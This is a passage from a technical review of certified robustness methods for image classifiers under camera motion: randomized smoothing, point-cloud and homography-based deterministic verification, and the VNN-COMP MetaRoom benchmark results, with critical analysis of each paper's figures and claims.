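The result also depends on a denoiser, a diffusion model that other researchers had trained to remove Gaussian noise from images. It cleans each noisy copy before the copy goes to the classifier. The smoothing proof holds for any base classifier, so the denoiser and network together can count as one. Hu and colleagues left the denoiser unchanged and trained the classifier on its output for one pass through the data. At 10 mm, the denoiser added 17 percentage points. Without it, pixel-wise smoothing reached only 45 percent of the baseline's certified accuracy. At 20 mm, it reached 63 percent even with the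 denoiser.

The baseline is weak here. In 2022, camera motion smoothing certified 81.7 percent of the same kind of test images at a radius of 100 mm, ten times as large. The drop is likely due to training. In 2022, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each axis, on images without noise. For the 2024 comparison, they fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on camera motions along all six axes mixed together, with pixel noise added. They used the same networks for both methods to be fair, but camera motion smoothing adds no pixel noise, so it was tested with networks trained for a different task.

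The baseline's radius formula is tight only for a given smoothed classifier. Hu and colleagues call the baseline an upper bound because of this tightness, but pixel-wise smoothing produces a different smoothed classifier, and the theory does not rule out a higher certified accuracy for it.

The pixel-wise method compares less favorably at the radii used in 2022. For a depth translation of 100 mm, the paper's best pixel-wise result is 14.2 percent, obtained without the denoiser, compared with 81.7 percent in 2022.

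### The cost of the noise

For ResNet-50 with σ = 0.75 and no denoiser, Hu and colleagues found that most of the loss occurs before the camera moves. They used 100 poses for the empirical test.

| Motion and radius | Benign accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, 10 mm | 30.8% | 28.3% | 14.0% |
| Depth, 20 mm | 30.8% | 27.5% | 11.7% |
| Depth, 100 mm | 30.8% | 25.8% | 9.1% |
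| Yaw, 0.25° | 31.6% | 27.5% | 10.8% |
| Yaw, 0.5° | 31.6% | 25.8% | 9.2% |
| Yaw, 2.5° | 31.6% | 11.7% | 5.8% |

With so much noise, the classifier labels fewer than a third of the images correctly even with the camera at rest. A depth translation of 10 mm lowers this accuracy by only 2.5 points, but about half of the images that pass the hundred-pose test have no certificate. A better covering argument could at most double certified accuracy at this radius. Any further gain would require a classifier that is more accurate on noisy images, which explains why the denoiser helps so much.

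The choice of σ again trades accuracy against radius. These are the certified accuracies of ResNet-50 with the exact step and no denoiser, in percent:

| Noise σ | Depth, 10 mm | Sideways, 5 mm | Vertical, 5 mm | Pitch, 0.25° | Yaw, 0.25° | Roll, 0.7° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| 0.75 | 14.0 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 9.2 |

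The middle setting is best on every axis. A few of these figures are uncertain. For example, the figure for pitch at σ = 0.5 is 14.2 percent in one of the paper's tables and 18.3 percent in another.

A rough calculation shows why σ = 0.25 does so badly. In the yaw experiment, the image moves about a thousandth of a pixel between neighbouring views. A point leaves its pixel after at most about one pixel of movement, so on average at least 14 of the 14,400 pixels switch to a new point at each step. With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, a σ of 0.25 leaves a budget of about 0.68 for the squared change, which allows each of the 14 pixels to change by about 13 percent of the brightness range per channel. A σ of 0.5 allows 25 percent. MetaRoom's rough wall texture probably makes such changes common. Depth translation is the exception, perhaps because the image hardly moves. A point at the object's distance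 shifts by less than 0.3 pixels even at the edge of the image.

#### More views and a larger network

For yaw, ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose from 8.3 percent with 1,000 views to 14.2 percent with 3,000 and 15.0 percent with 5,000, then stayed at that level as more views were added. With more views, neighboring views differ less, so more images meet the condition. The one-frame version uses more views than the version with the full cloud, which explains how it can score slightly higher despite using less information about the scene. The runs with 1,000 to 3,000 views should not count as certificates, because yaw needs about 3,400 by the paper's calculation.

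With σ = 0.5, ResNet-101 did worse than the smaller ResNet-50 on five axes and equalled it on pitch. For depth translation, ResNet-101 certified 15.0 percent of the images at 10 mm and 10.8 percent at 100 mm, compared with 22.3 and 14.2 percent for ResNet-50. Hu and colleagues attribute the worse results to overfitting. With σ = 0.25, ResNet-101 was slightly ahead on vertical translation and pitch, so the effect of size isn't consistent.

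### Limitations

Hu and colleagues list three main limitations. Their theorems assume that images are computed by z-buffering, though they expect that the same partitioning could handle images that blend neighbouring colours. The method still requires some point cloud, and the one-frame version also requires an assumption about the shape of the scene. They did not test the method on a real camera or on outdoor driving scenes, for which they had no suitable dataset.

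Another limitation is that the covering argument needs views across the whole range of motions, although the smoothed classifier works for any camera motion. If one axis takes 3,500 views, a grid over two axes takes about 12 million. Random sampling of poses avoids this growth in the number of views.

### The same idea for cars

*COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) applies a very similar covering argument to driving systems that detect cars with a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and to the coordinates of the lidar points, with a separate strength for each. It then cuts the range of motion into small intervals and bounds how far any input can be from the nearest grid point. The motion is that of the car in front, not the camera. The car turns by up to 30 degrees either way, or its distance varies between 10 and 15 m.

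The output is a confidence score instead of a label, so the smoothed system returns the median score over the noisy copies. Let Mx and Mp be the largest gaps in the image and in the lidar data, and σx and σp the two noise strengths. For any position in the range, the median score is at least as high as a lower percentile of the scores at the nearest grid point. That percentile is

Φ(−√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)).

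If the square root is 0.5, for example, this is the 31st percentile. The certified score is the lowest such value on the grid.

The two methods differ in how they bound the gaps. Huang and colleagues assume that within a small enough interval, no two inputs are farther apart than the inputs at its two ends. The patchwork property of Hu and colleagues would imply this, but the assumption is weaker and does not require a point cloud or z-buffering. However, it gives a bound of D instead of D/√2, and it has no proof. An earlier version, *COMMIT* (2024), describes the assumption as hard to prove and supports it with random pairs of images from six locations. For rotation, those pairs came from windows 0.06 degrees wide, while the certificates use intervals of 0.1 degrees. The thin wire from the earlier example would violate this assumption too, since it allows two identical end views with a different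 image between them.

With intervals this coarse, 600 cover the full 60 degrees of rotation, and each takes 1,000 noisy samples. A camera-only system had a certificate for detecting the car with at least 80 percent confidence in 47 of 62 simulated scenes. Of the systems that combined both sensors, FocalsConv had one in all 62 scenes and CLOCs in 31. Only CLOCs had certificates for the car's position at 30 degrees, in 33 scenes. Huang and colleagues conclude that current two-sensor systems are more robust than single-sensor ones, but the camera-only system did better than CLOCs on detection under rotation. When the distance varied from 10 to 15 m, FocalsConv had no certificates. One of the figures published for a third combined system, MVX-Net, must be a mistake, because its certified detection rate at 30 degrees is 99.71 percent, higher than the 93.55 percent found by testing the same smoothed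 system.

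## Deterministic verification from a dense point cloud

Both smoothing methods can produce a false certificate, which certifies an image that the classifier gets wrong at some pose. Hu, Liu and Zhao (2023) consider this unacceptable in safety-critical uses. Their workshop paper, *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, replaces sampling with mathematical bounds. They describe their method as the first deterministic one for camera motion.

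Smoothing can make false certificates much rarer with little loss of radius, which weakens the objection to it. A better reason to want deterministic verification is that it certifies the original network on a single image, without added noise or voting.

### From a point cloud to bounds on every pixel

A pixel in an image computed from a point cloud takes only a finite number of values over any range of camera motion, each on its own interval. Hu, Liu and Zhao divide the range finely enough to account for every pixel, then use linear programming to find straight lines that bound each pixel's value from above and below. An existing neural network verifier uses these bounds to try to prove that the classifier's prediction stays the same across the range.

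Linear programming finds the best values for some unknowns under linear constraints. In one natural setup, the unknowns are the slope and height of a line that must stay at or above the pixel's value at both ends of every stretch, and the program minimizes the line's average height. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 for the first three quarters of the range and then jumps to 0.8. The best upper line starts at 0.2 and passes through 0.8 at the jump. Its average height is 0.6, while a flat upper bound would be at 0.8. The best lower line is flat at 0.2, so the sloping upper line reduces the average gap between the bounds by a third.

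According to the abstract, the method is sound (it never gives a false certificate) and complete, and it takes less computation than smoothing at small radii, though the abstract doesn't define "small". A complete verifier that receives these lines settles every question about the images between them, but some of those images come from no camera pose. Settling every question about the camera motion itself requires repeatedly dividing the range until such images no longer affect the result.

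### How bounds pass through a network

A verifier starts with bounds on the pixels and computes bounds layer by layer until it reaches the output. Most layers compute weighted sums of their inputs, which are easy to bound. The difficulty comes from the non-linear function between layers, usually ReLU, defined as max(0, z).

A toy network with two pixels, a and b, shows the problem. Each pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network computes

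h₁ = max(0, a − b)  
h₂ = max(0, 2(a − b) − 0.2)  
m = 0.12 − h₁ + h₂

where m is the score of the correct label minus the score of its rival. The label is safe as long as m stays positive.

The crudest method tracks a separate interval for each number. The difference a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 0.2. The worst combination is h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 0, which gives m = −0.08, so this method gives no proof. But that combination can't happen, because if h₁ is 0.2, then a − b is 0.2, and h₂ is 0.2 as well.

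Linear bounds preserve this connection. Over the allowed range, h₁ is at most 0.5(a − b) + 0.1, and h₂ is at least s · (2(a − b) − 0.2) for any slope s between 0 and 1. With s = 0.25, the terms in a − b cancel and leave m ≥ −0.03. This bound is closer to zero, but no other slope improves it, so linear bounds still don't prove that m is positive.

Now split the problem into two cases:

- If a is less than b, then h₁ is exactly 0, and m is at least 0.12.
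- If a is at least b, then h₁ is exactly a − b. With s = 0.5 the terms cancel again, and m is at least 0.02.

Both bounds are positive, so the label does not change for any allowed pair of pixels. The bound of 0.02 is exact, since m takes that value when a − b is 0.1.

Branch and bound repeats this on a large scale. The verifier splits a case it can't settle, computes new bounds for each half, drops the halves it has proved, and continues with the rest. In a ReLU network, each ReLU is either on or off. Once the verifier has fixed all of them, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer. The method is therefore complete, but it can be impractically slow, because 50 undecided ReLUs allow about 10¹⁵ cases.

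The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2023, 2025 and 2026, combines these techniques. Ladner and colleagues report that its α part adjusts slopes like s by gradient ascent, and its β part feeds the constraints from each split back into the bounds. A verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. PyRAT, a French tool, splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs in larger networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Input splitting would suit one-axis camera motion if the input were the camera's position, because the verifier would only have to split one interval, but it is infeasible when the input is 5,376 separate pixel values.

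### A box around the motion curve

The competition added its MetaRoom benchmark in May 2023, a month before the workshop accepted the paper. The benchmark is simpler than the paper's method because it replaces the sloping lines with the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier has to show that the network picks the correct label out of 20 for every combination of values within the resulting 5,376 intervals.

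These combinations form a box, while the camera motion traces only a thin path through it. For example, suppose a bright vertical line, one pixel wide, moves across three pixel columns as the camera turns. The camera can record three images, with the line in the left, middle or right column. But each of the 96 pixels in those columns (32 rows of three) is bright in one image and dark in the other two, so within the box each pixel can vary independently between dark and bright. The box therefore contains an image with no line, one with a line three pixels wide, and about 8 × 10²⁸ black-and-white patterns in all.

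Some of the extra images are useful. If the camera moves within the range while its shutter is open, every pixel of the ideal blurred image lies between that pixel's lowest and highest values over the range. A proof for the box therefore covers this kind of motion blur, while a certificate for the path alone does not.

For larger motions, though, the box becomes too big for any verifier to help. Suppose the benchmark images have the same field of view as the original MetaRoom images. A yaw of 2.5 degrees then moves the image by 5.9 pixels in either direction, and an object 20 cm wide at 2.8 m spans only 9.6 pixels. Every pixel that the object covers at one pose shows the background at another, so the box contains an image without the object. The boxes for an apple and a wine glass would both contain the same empty table, and no classifier can give that image both labels.

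### The benchmark's results

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists MetaRoom among the unscored benchmarks, but by 2026 it was scored. The table shows how many problems each tool settled in 2023 and in 2026, when the set had 100 problems.

| Tool | Proved, 2023 | Refuted, 2023 | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 | Not settled, 2026 |
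|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 94 | 5 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Bright | – | – | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 93 | 2 | 93 | 5 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 92 | 5 | 92 | 6 | 2 |
| NNV | – | – | 92 | 4 | 4 |
| N2v | – | – | 91 | 5 | 4 |
| CORA | – | – | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| nnenum | 51 | 2 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| SobolBox | – | – | 0 | 4 | 96 |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The last column combines timeouts, crashes and "unknown" answers, which the published table doesn't separate. For Agate, an early prototype, it also includes four wrong results.

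"Refuted" means that the tool found a counterexample somewhere in the box, which need not be an image that a camera could record.

The benchmark was already nearly solved in 2023, and it does little to distinguish the good tools from one another. In 2026, eight tools all proved the same 90 problems. Some but not all of the eight proved three more, and no tool solved one remaining problem. Time was rarely the obstacle, since the rules allow six hours for a whole benchmark, or 3.6 minutes per problem on average if there are 100, and α,β-CROWN typically needed less than a second after start-up.

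### What is left to prove at a hundredth of a millimetre

The tiny radii explain much of this. Over a yaw range of ±0.00025 degrees, the image moves by about 0.0012 pixels in total, which carries roughly one point in 800 across a pixel border. Of the image's 1,792 pixels, about two would lose the point that colours them, and about two would gain a new point in front. So perhaps four pixels in the box can change.

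For depth translation, the expected number is below one. Many of those problems probably contain a single image, in which case the proof is just one run of the network.

nnenum's results fit this estimate. It missed 43 of the 93 proofs that the best tools found. One of the 43 was hard for other tools too. The other 42 are exactly the problems that NNV finished fastest for each of the benchmark's two networks. A plausible explanation is that nothing varies in these 42 boxes and nnenum fails on such inputs.

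The high scores are therefore weak evidence that deterministic verification can handle camera motion. They show that current tools are reliable and quick on small networks when very few pixels change. Network size may not be the main barrier, because in another 2026 benchmark α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. Those problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel.

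#### Covering a larger range in pieces

Proofs for neighbouring ranges on the same axis can be joined, as long as each box is computed from the point cloud at that range's position on the axis. Covering 2.5 degrees of yaw in either direction takes 10,000 ranges of the benchmark's size, as does covering depth translation of up to 10 cm. At one second per range, either takes just under three hours per test image, plus the time to compute the boxes. Every range needs a proof, and one actual misclassification anywhere rules out a certificate for the whole interval.

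One can also prove robustness without a verifier. The image changes only when a pixel switches to another point, so one can compute every camera position where this happens and run the network once on the image for each interval between them. If the network labels all these images correctly, it is robust over the whole range of motion, and any image it mislabels is a real counterexample.

The pixel-wise smoothing experiments allow a rough estimate of the running time. For a yaw of up to 0.25 degrees, at least 14 pixels switch in each of about 3,400 steps, so there are 48,000 or more different images. At the smoothing baseline's 0.2 seconds per image, checking them all takes about 2.7 hours. The method works for a ResNet-50 as well as for a tiny network. But it proves nothing about blurred images or about a real camera whose pixels blend several colours. Proofs for boxes tolerate at least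 some of these differences.

### Errors in the verifier itself

The software that computes a deterministic certificate can have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one. Some of these penalties may be for faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. The α,β-CROWN penalty came from SoundnessBench, a benchmark with counterexamples deliberately hidden where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. Agate was the only tool penalized on MetaRoom.

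Vibecheck came second overall with no penalties. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", which usually means that an AI system wrote most of the code from a person's instructions. The lack of penalties in the competition is good evidence for such a tool, but a safety authority would probably want more evidence.

Rounding is a subtler problem because computers store numbers with limited precision. In 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample can produce different outputs on different hardware. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to lie exactly within the allowed input range. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalise another tool's proof. Rounding can also affect proofs when the margin is tiny, and only some tools allow for this. PyRAT's developers, for example, say its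 bounds do.

Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring every tool to output its proof in a checkable form. A small, separate program could then confirm the certificate, so nobody would need to trust the verifier that found it.

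## Deterministic verification for flat scenes

If the part of the scene that matters is flat, like a runway or a road marking, a short formula can replace the point cloud. Durand and colleagues at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence built a deterministic method on this formula and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026.

### Deriving the homography

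Let P be a point's position in the original camera's coordinates, and RP + t its position in the moved camera's coordinates. R and t convert old coordinates into new ones, so they are opposite in direction to the camera's own rotation and shift.

Every point on a flat surface satisfies

nᵀP + d = 0,

where n is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the surface, nᵀP is the dot product of n and P, and d is the distance from the original camera to the plane of the surface. Therefore −nᵀP/d equals 1, and multiplying t by it changes nothing:

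RP + t = RP − t nᵀP/d = (R − t nᵀ/d) P.

The original pixel p₀ = (u₀, v₀, 1) fixes P except for its depth Z, because P = Z K⁻¹p₀. Projecting the point into the new image divides by the new depth, so the factor Z cancels. The new pixel is

p = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹ p₀,

after dividing the result by its third coordinate. The matrix in front of p₀ is the homography.

If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the homography reduces to K R K⁻¹. This holds for a scene of any shape because pure rotation causes no parallax.

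The yaw case has a simple form. Let β be the angle between the viewing direction and the line of sight of a pixel's column, so that u = cx + f tan β. When the camera yaws by ψ, that line of sight turns by ψ as well. The pixel at (u, v) in the new image therefore shows what was originally at

u₀ = cx + f tan(β + ψ)  
v₀ = cy + (v − cy) · cos β / cos(β + ψ).

This is equivalent to the longer formula in the paper. It maps the new image to the old one, which is the direction the method requires.

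### Following one pixel

In one of the paper's examples, a camera yaws by up to 10 degrees in front of a traffic sign. At one of the angles, the inverse mapping takes the pixel at row 34, column 47 of the new image to row 34.4, column 53.5 of the original. That position lies between four pixels, so bilinear interpolation mixes 30 percent of each of the two pixels in row 34 with 20 percent of each of the two in row 35. Repeating this at every angle gives a curve of pixel value against yaw, which in this example goes from black to white to grey.

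A verifier can't use such a curve directly, so it needs straight lines above and below it. DeepG uses one line on each side, which can fit poorly. Suppose the focal length is 43 pixels and the image is black except for a white vertical stripe, one pixel wide, just to the right of the centre column. As the camera yaws to the right, a pixel in the centre column brightens to white at about 1.3 degrees and returns to black at about 2.7. This tent-shaped curve has an average height of 0.5 over this range, but any straight line above it averages at least 1. Two lines, one rising and one falling, fit the curve almost exactly.

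Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced bounds of this kind for rotating, shifting, scaling and shearing a flat image in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*. Two of the team, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, also co-wrote the 2026 paper. The team divides the range into parts and computes the pixel's value at random sample points. For each part, a linear program finds the line with the smallest average gap to the samples in that part, subject to staying on the correct side of every sample in the whole range. The upper bound at any angle is the lowest of the upper lines, and the lower bound is the highest of the lower lines.

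The gain from using two lines per side depended on the network. On a small convolutional network, the share of 50 MNIST images that could be proved robust rose from 20 to 48 percent for a 10-degree rotation and from 0 to 32 percent for a shift. On a two-layer network, it rose by at most 6 percentage points. For a mixture of rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 66.0 percent, compared with DeepG's published 54.2 percent. Single lines also achieved all but one percentage point of that improvement, mainly because of a stronger verifier.

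### Shifting the lines until they are sound

As in DeepG, the lines may still cut through the curve between the samples, and the Lipschitz step finds out by how much. Call the amount by which a line is on the wrong side of the curve the violation, and let L be a limit on how fast the violation can change with the angle. Between two angles a and b, the violation is then at most

½ · (violation at a + violation at b + L · (b − a)).

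This is because the violation can rise by at most L per degree from either end, and the steepest possible lines from the two ends meet at this height.

L has to account for both the slope of the line and the fastest rate at which the pixel's value changes. In the tent example, each is about 0.75 per degree, so L is about 1.5. If the line touches the curve at two angles a tenth of a degree apart, the violation between them is at most 0.075. Halving the interval halves this limit. The algorithm keeps splitting intervals that could contain a larger violation than the largest found so far. It stops when no interval could contain a violation that exceeds the largest found by more than a tolerance, which was 0.01 in the experiments. It then moves the line by the largest violation found plus the tolerance, which makes the line a valid bound at every angle.

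According to a list of corrections dated April 2026, the code for Batten's method left out a term, the slope of the line in L. Without that term, the shift can be too small and the bound unsound. It is unclear from the wording whether the error was only in the original code or also in the version that produced the new results. Durand and colleagues published an earlier version of the supplement without this list. Its certified shares are identical to those in the later version, so either the correction made no difference or nobody reran the experiments.

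#### The critical angle

For a homography, L may not exist, because the yaw formula contains tan(β + ψ), which grows without limit as β + ψ approaches 90°. At 90°, the pixel's new line of sight is parallel to the original image plane and never meets it. The critical yaw is therefore 90° − β for a pixel right of centre, and the corresponding angle to the left for a pixel left of centre.

The pixel's value stays finite because the line of sight leaves the original photograph well before the critical angle, and the method fills in a substitute value from there on. But the speed of the inverse mapping, f/cos²(β + ψ), has no upper limit near that angle, so the Lipschitz argument fails. Durand and colleagues found critical angles between 72 and 90 degrees in practice. None of their tests went beyond 20 degrees, so excluding the critical angle doesn't affect them. On a range that excludes it, the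 speed is highest at one of the two ends, so the maximum is easy to compute.

#### Speed and tightness

Since Batten's method can't handle perspective, Durand and colleagues compared the two implementations on plain 2D rotations. The times are per image.

| Rotation range and dataset | Time, Batten | Time, Durand | Reduction in the area between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°, MNIST | 87.6 s | 7.0 s | 0.6% |
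| 5°, CIFAR-10 | 910.3 s | 98.7 s | 1.0% |
| 20°, MNIST | 90.3 s | 36.2 s | 5.6% |
| 20°, CIFAR-10 | 891.0 s | 530.9 s | 7.3% |

The paper claims a speedup of up to 89 percent, which is the CIFAR-10 figure at 5 degrees, but on MNIST the time fell by 92 percent. Most of the gain at small angles comes from processing pixels in parallel, and the rest comes from fewer splits in the Lipschitz step. The bounds are barely tighter at 5 degrees.

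### Certified shares on six axes

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 test images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset. They adapted VENUS, a complete verifier, to piecewise-linear bounds. The table gives the percentage of images certified. Numbers in brackets show how many images were still undecided when the verifier ran out of time.

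| Motion and range | MNIST, 2 layers | MNIST, 4 layers | MNIST, 6 layers | CIFAR-10, base | CIFAR-10, wide | CIFAR-10, deep | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 74 | 62 | 83 | 85 (3) | 71 (4) | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 53 | 42 | 24 | 33 (28) | 13 (18) | 0 |
| Depth, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 52 | 40 | 21 | 19 (33) | 9 (13) | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 4 | 2 | 10 (1) | 5 (47) | 2 (4) | 0 |
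| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 15 | 7 (3) | 7 (1) | 6 (50) | 1 (4) | 0 |
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 63 | 48 | 69 | 73 (11) | 57 (4) | 0 |

The traffic-sign network had 178 timeouts across the six motions, and the paper doesn't give a count for each motion. All the ranges run in one direction only, so a certificate for yaw covers a turn to one side but not the other.

Roll and sideways translation have the highest shares everywhere except on the traffic signs. Durand and colleagues attribute this to their being affine transformations, which training often includes. A simpler explanation for roll is that it moves the picture less than yaw does at the same angle. The images came without a focal length, so the researchers chose one. A smallest critical angle of 72 degrees implies a focal length of about 43 pixels for the 28-pixel-wide MNIST images. At that focal length, a yaw of 5 degrees moves the middle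 of the picture by 3.8 pixels, while a roll of 5 degrees moves the middle of an edge by only 1.2 pixels and the centre not at all. Yaw over this range is also close to affine, since a plain shift approximates it to within about half a pixel.

Undecided cases make it hard to compare networks. The wide CIFAR-10 network has certificates for 6 images under yaw, but more time could raise that number to as many as 56.

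#### Why the share falls to zero at 10 degrees

For the two-layer MNIST network, the certified share falls steadily as the yaw range grows:

| Yaw from 0 to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of this fall is probably genuine. By the estimate above, a 10-degree yaw moves a digit by 7.6 pixels. MNIST digits have a margin of only about four pixels on each side, so the edge of a wide digit leaves the picture. A fully connected network also has no built-in way to recognise a digit in a new position.

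But loose bounds must account for part of it. A single set of bounds had to cover the whole range, and the more a pixel's curve bends, the more extra images fit between the lines. The work of Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA gives an idea of how much this can matter. They certified 98 percent of rotated MNIST digits, which was every image the network had labelled correctly, by cutting the range of 30 degrees either way into 1-degree pieces. With 6-degree pieces, they certified 86 percent. Batten's piecewise bounds raised that to 91 percent with the same 6-degree pieces, so they helped less than cutting the range more finely.

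Batten and colleagues argued against splitting the range because each piece needs its own run of the verifier. This objection is weak when a fast incomplete verifier runs on a GPU. Verifying the finer pieces this way took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with the 28.3 seconds reported for the piecewise method on a CPU. Durand and colleagues call splitting the usual remedy for large ranges but don't include it in their table.

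### What zero percent means for the traffic signs

Of the 600 cases (100 images under each of six motions), 178 timed out. At most one of the six zeros can be due entirely to timeouts, so the verifier must have reached a negative answer for some images under each of the other five motions.

A negative answer from VENUS still doesn't prove that the classifier fails, because some of the images between the bounds don't correspond to any camera angle. When Batten and colleagues sheared 50 MNIST images, single-line bounds led to proofs of robustness for 20 percent of them and counterexamples for the other 80 percent. The tighter bounds led to proofs for 26 percent and counterexamples for 74 percent. Three more images were therefore proved robust, so their earlier counterexamples can't have been real sheared images, although Batten and colleagues call them valid.

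An image can also count as uncertified because the network misclassifies it before the camera moves. The paper doesn't report benign accuracy for these images.

Because all the bounds share the same angle, each counterexample includes an angle, and one can easily compute the true image at that angle and run the network on it. One could also test a hundred angles per image. The paper reports neither test, so it gives no upper limit on robustness to compare with its certified shares. Its results show only that this network has not been certified on any of the 100 images. Its stronger conclusion, that such networks lack robustness, may well be right, since they also do badly against small pixel changes. But the verifier clearly had difficulty too, averaging 89 minutes, compared with 8 seconds for MNIST and 41 seconds for CIFAR-10. The network's file name suggests quantised layers, which compute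 with very few distinct values and may be hard to verify.

### The runway classifier

The most practical experiment uses a network that detects whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between landing and going around. Durand and colleagues trained a small residual network on LARD, a collection of landing-approach images, which they shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to make verification feasible. They counted a runway as visible if it covered more than 25 pixels and absent if it covered less than one, and excluded the images in between. The network labelled 594 of 656 test images correctly, missing 26 runways and reporting 36 that weren't there.

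The images to verify came from those the classifier had labelled correctly. The method certified 16 percent of them for translations of 10 cm and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. Training had included random shifts, rotations and changes of perspective, but nothing designed to make certification easier.

These numbers are surprisingly low for such small movements. If the camera looks ahead from a height of 100 m, a 10 cm shift in any direction moves the ground in a 32-pixel image by less than 0.02 pixels, so there is hardly any real image change to certify. The tolerance of the Lipschitz step may explain the result. It moves every bound outwards by at least 0.01, or about 2.5 of 255 brightness levels, even for a pixel that doesn't change. If the runway experiment used the same tolerance as the others, each certificate had to cover an L-infinity ball of that size as well as the camera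 motion, which is difficult for a network with ordinary training. Repeating the test with a tolerance of 0.001 would show how much of the 84 percent is due to the method.

Rotation is a more substantial test because, with a 60-degree field of view, a 1-degree yaw moves the image by about half a pixel, enough to change every edge. But without a search for actual failures, the 1 percent figure could be due to a fragile classifier, loose bounds or both.

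### How realistic the assumptions are

For rotation, the only invented part of the image is the strip that comes into view. Most of the experiments fill it with black. On the MNIST digits this does no harm, because their background is black anyway. On CIFAR-10, a yaw of 5 degrees replaces between four and five of the 32 columns, and the choice of filling affects the result:

| Yaw on CIFAR-10 | Black | Grey | Edge pixels repeated | Mirror image | Wrapped around |
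|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5° | 34% | 33% | 42% | 42% | 35% |
| 0 to 5° | 7% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 7% |

Repeating or mirroring the image avoids a hard black border, and the classifier performs better, but mirroring made no difference on the traffic signs. None of these fillings matches what a turning camera would record, so strictly speaking the certificates don't apply to real photographs. A system that crops its network's input from a wider photograph could avoid the problem by taking the missing strip from the rest of that photograph.

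The effect of translation depends on the plane, and the translation experiments are harder to interpret. The formulas in the supplement assume that the camera looks horizontally across flat ground. A sideways shift then becomes a shear, in which each row slides in proportion to its distance from the horizon, and the rows above the horizon slide the opposite way from those below. A real camera would not produce this shear, because when it moves to the right, everything in front of it moves to the left in the image or, if very far away, stays put. The upper half of the image also moves the wrong way for vertical and depth translation, because the formulas treat it as ground behind the camera.

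This does no harm if the ground fills the picture or the classifier ignores the sky. But a digit, a frog or a traffic sign doesn't lie on the ground with the horizon through its middle. If the benchmark tests used these formulas, as the paper's explanation of the sideways results suggests, their translation results measure robustness to certain image distortions and are weak evidence of robustness to a moving camera. For a sign that faces the camera, the same general homography would give a plain shift. If a sign 60 cm wide fills the picture, a sideways movement of 1 m would take it entirely out of view.

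The size of the distortion also depends on the camera's height above the ground, which the paper doesn't give for these tests, so the range of 1 m can't be converted into pixels or compared with the 5 cm of the MetaRoom experiments. The printed formula for the sideways case divides one term by the focal length, but the matrix above it divides by the height. This is probably a misprint, since the researchers checked their speed limits numerically.

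The assumption most likely to fail outdoors is that nothing occludes the flat scene. A homography treats the whole image as one plane, so a lamp post in front of a sign keeps covering the same letters, when in reality it would move across them. A certificate for the flat scene then covers these unrealistic images instead of the ones the camera will record.

### Two claims to be first

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) claims in its abstract to present the "first deterministic provable defense framework against camera motion". Durand and colleagues write that robustness to camera motion "remains an open problem" and call their work the first general framework for formally verifying 3D projective transformations.

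The 2023 claim has priority on deterministic certificates for camera motion. Projecting a point cloud also involves perspective, so the 2026 claim holds only with the abstract's qualification that the verification uses no simulation, substitute networks or explicit model of how the image forms. The 2026 paper doesn't discuss the conflict. It describes all three papers by Hu and colleagues as pixel-wise smoothing that needs a point cloud, which is true only of the 2024 paper.

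In the point-cloud method, pixel values jump as the camera moves, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant and a proof requires locating the jumps. In the flat-scene method, bilinear interpolation makes pixel values change continuously, so samples and a bound on the rate of change are enough. This helps explain why the flat-scene method can attempt ranges of several degrees. A yaw of 5 degrees moves an MNIST image about 3,000 times as far, in pixels, as the typical yaw range in the competition's MetaRoom benchmark moves an image there.

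The experiments cover only one-axis motion, although the homography also allows motion along several axes. Each extra coordinate makes the parameter range harder to cover. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) addresses this problem for geometric changes by running a single space-filling curve through the whole range, which turns a search in several dimensions into a search along one line. The method estimates its limit on the rate of change during the search, so the result is a proof only if that estimate is high enough.

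### Certified pose estimation

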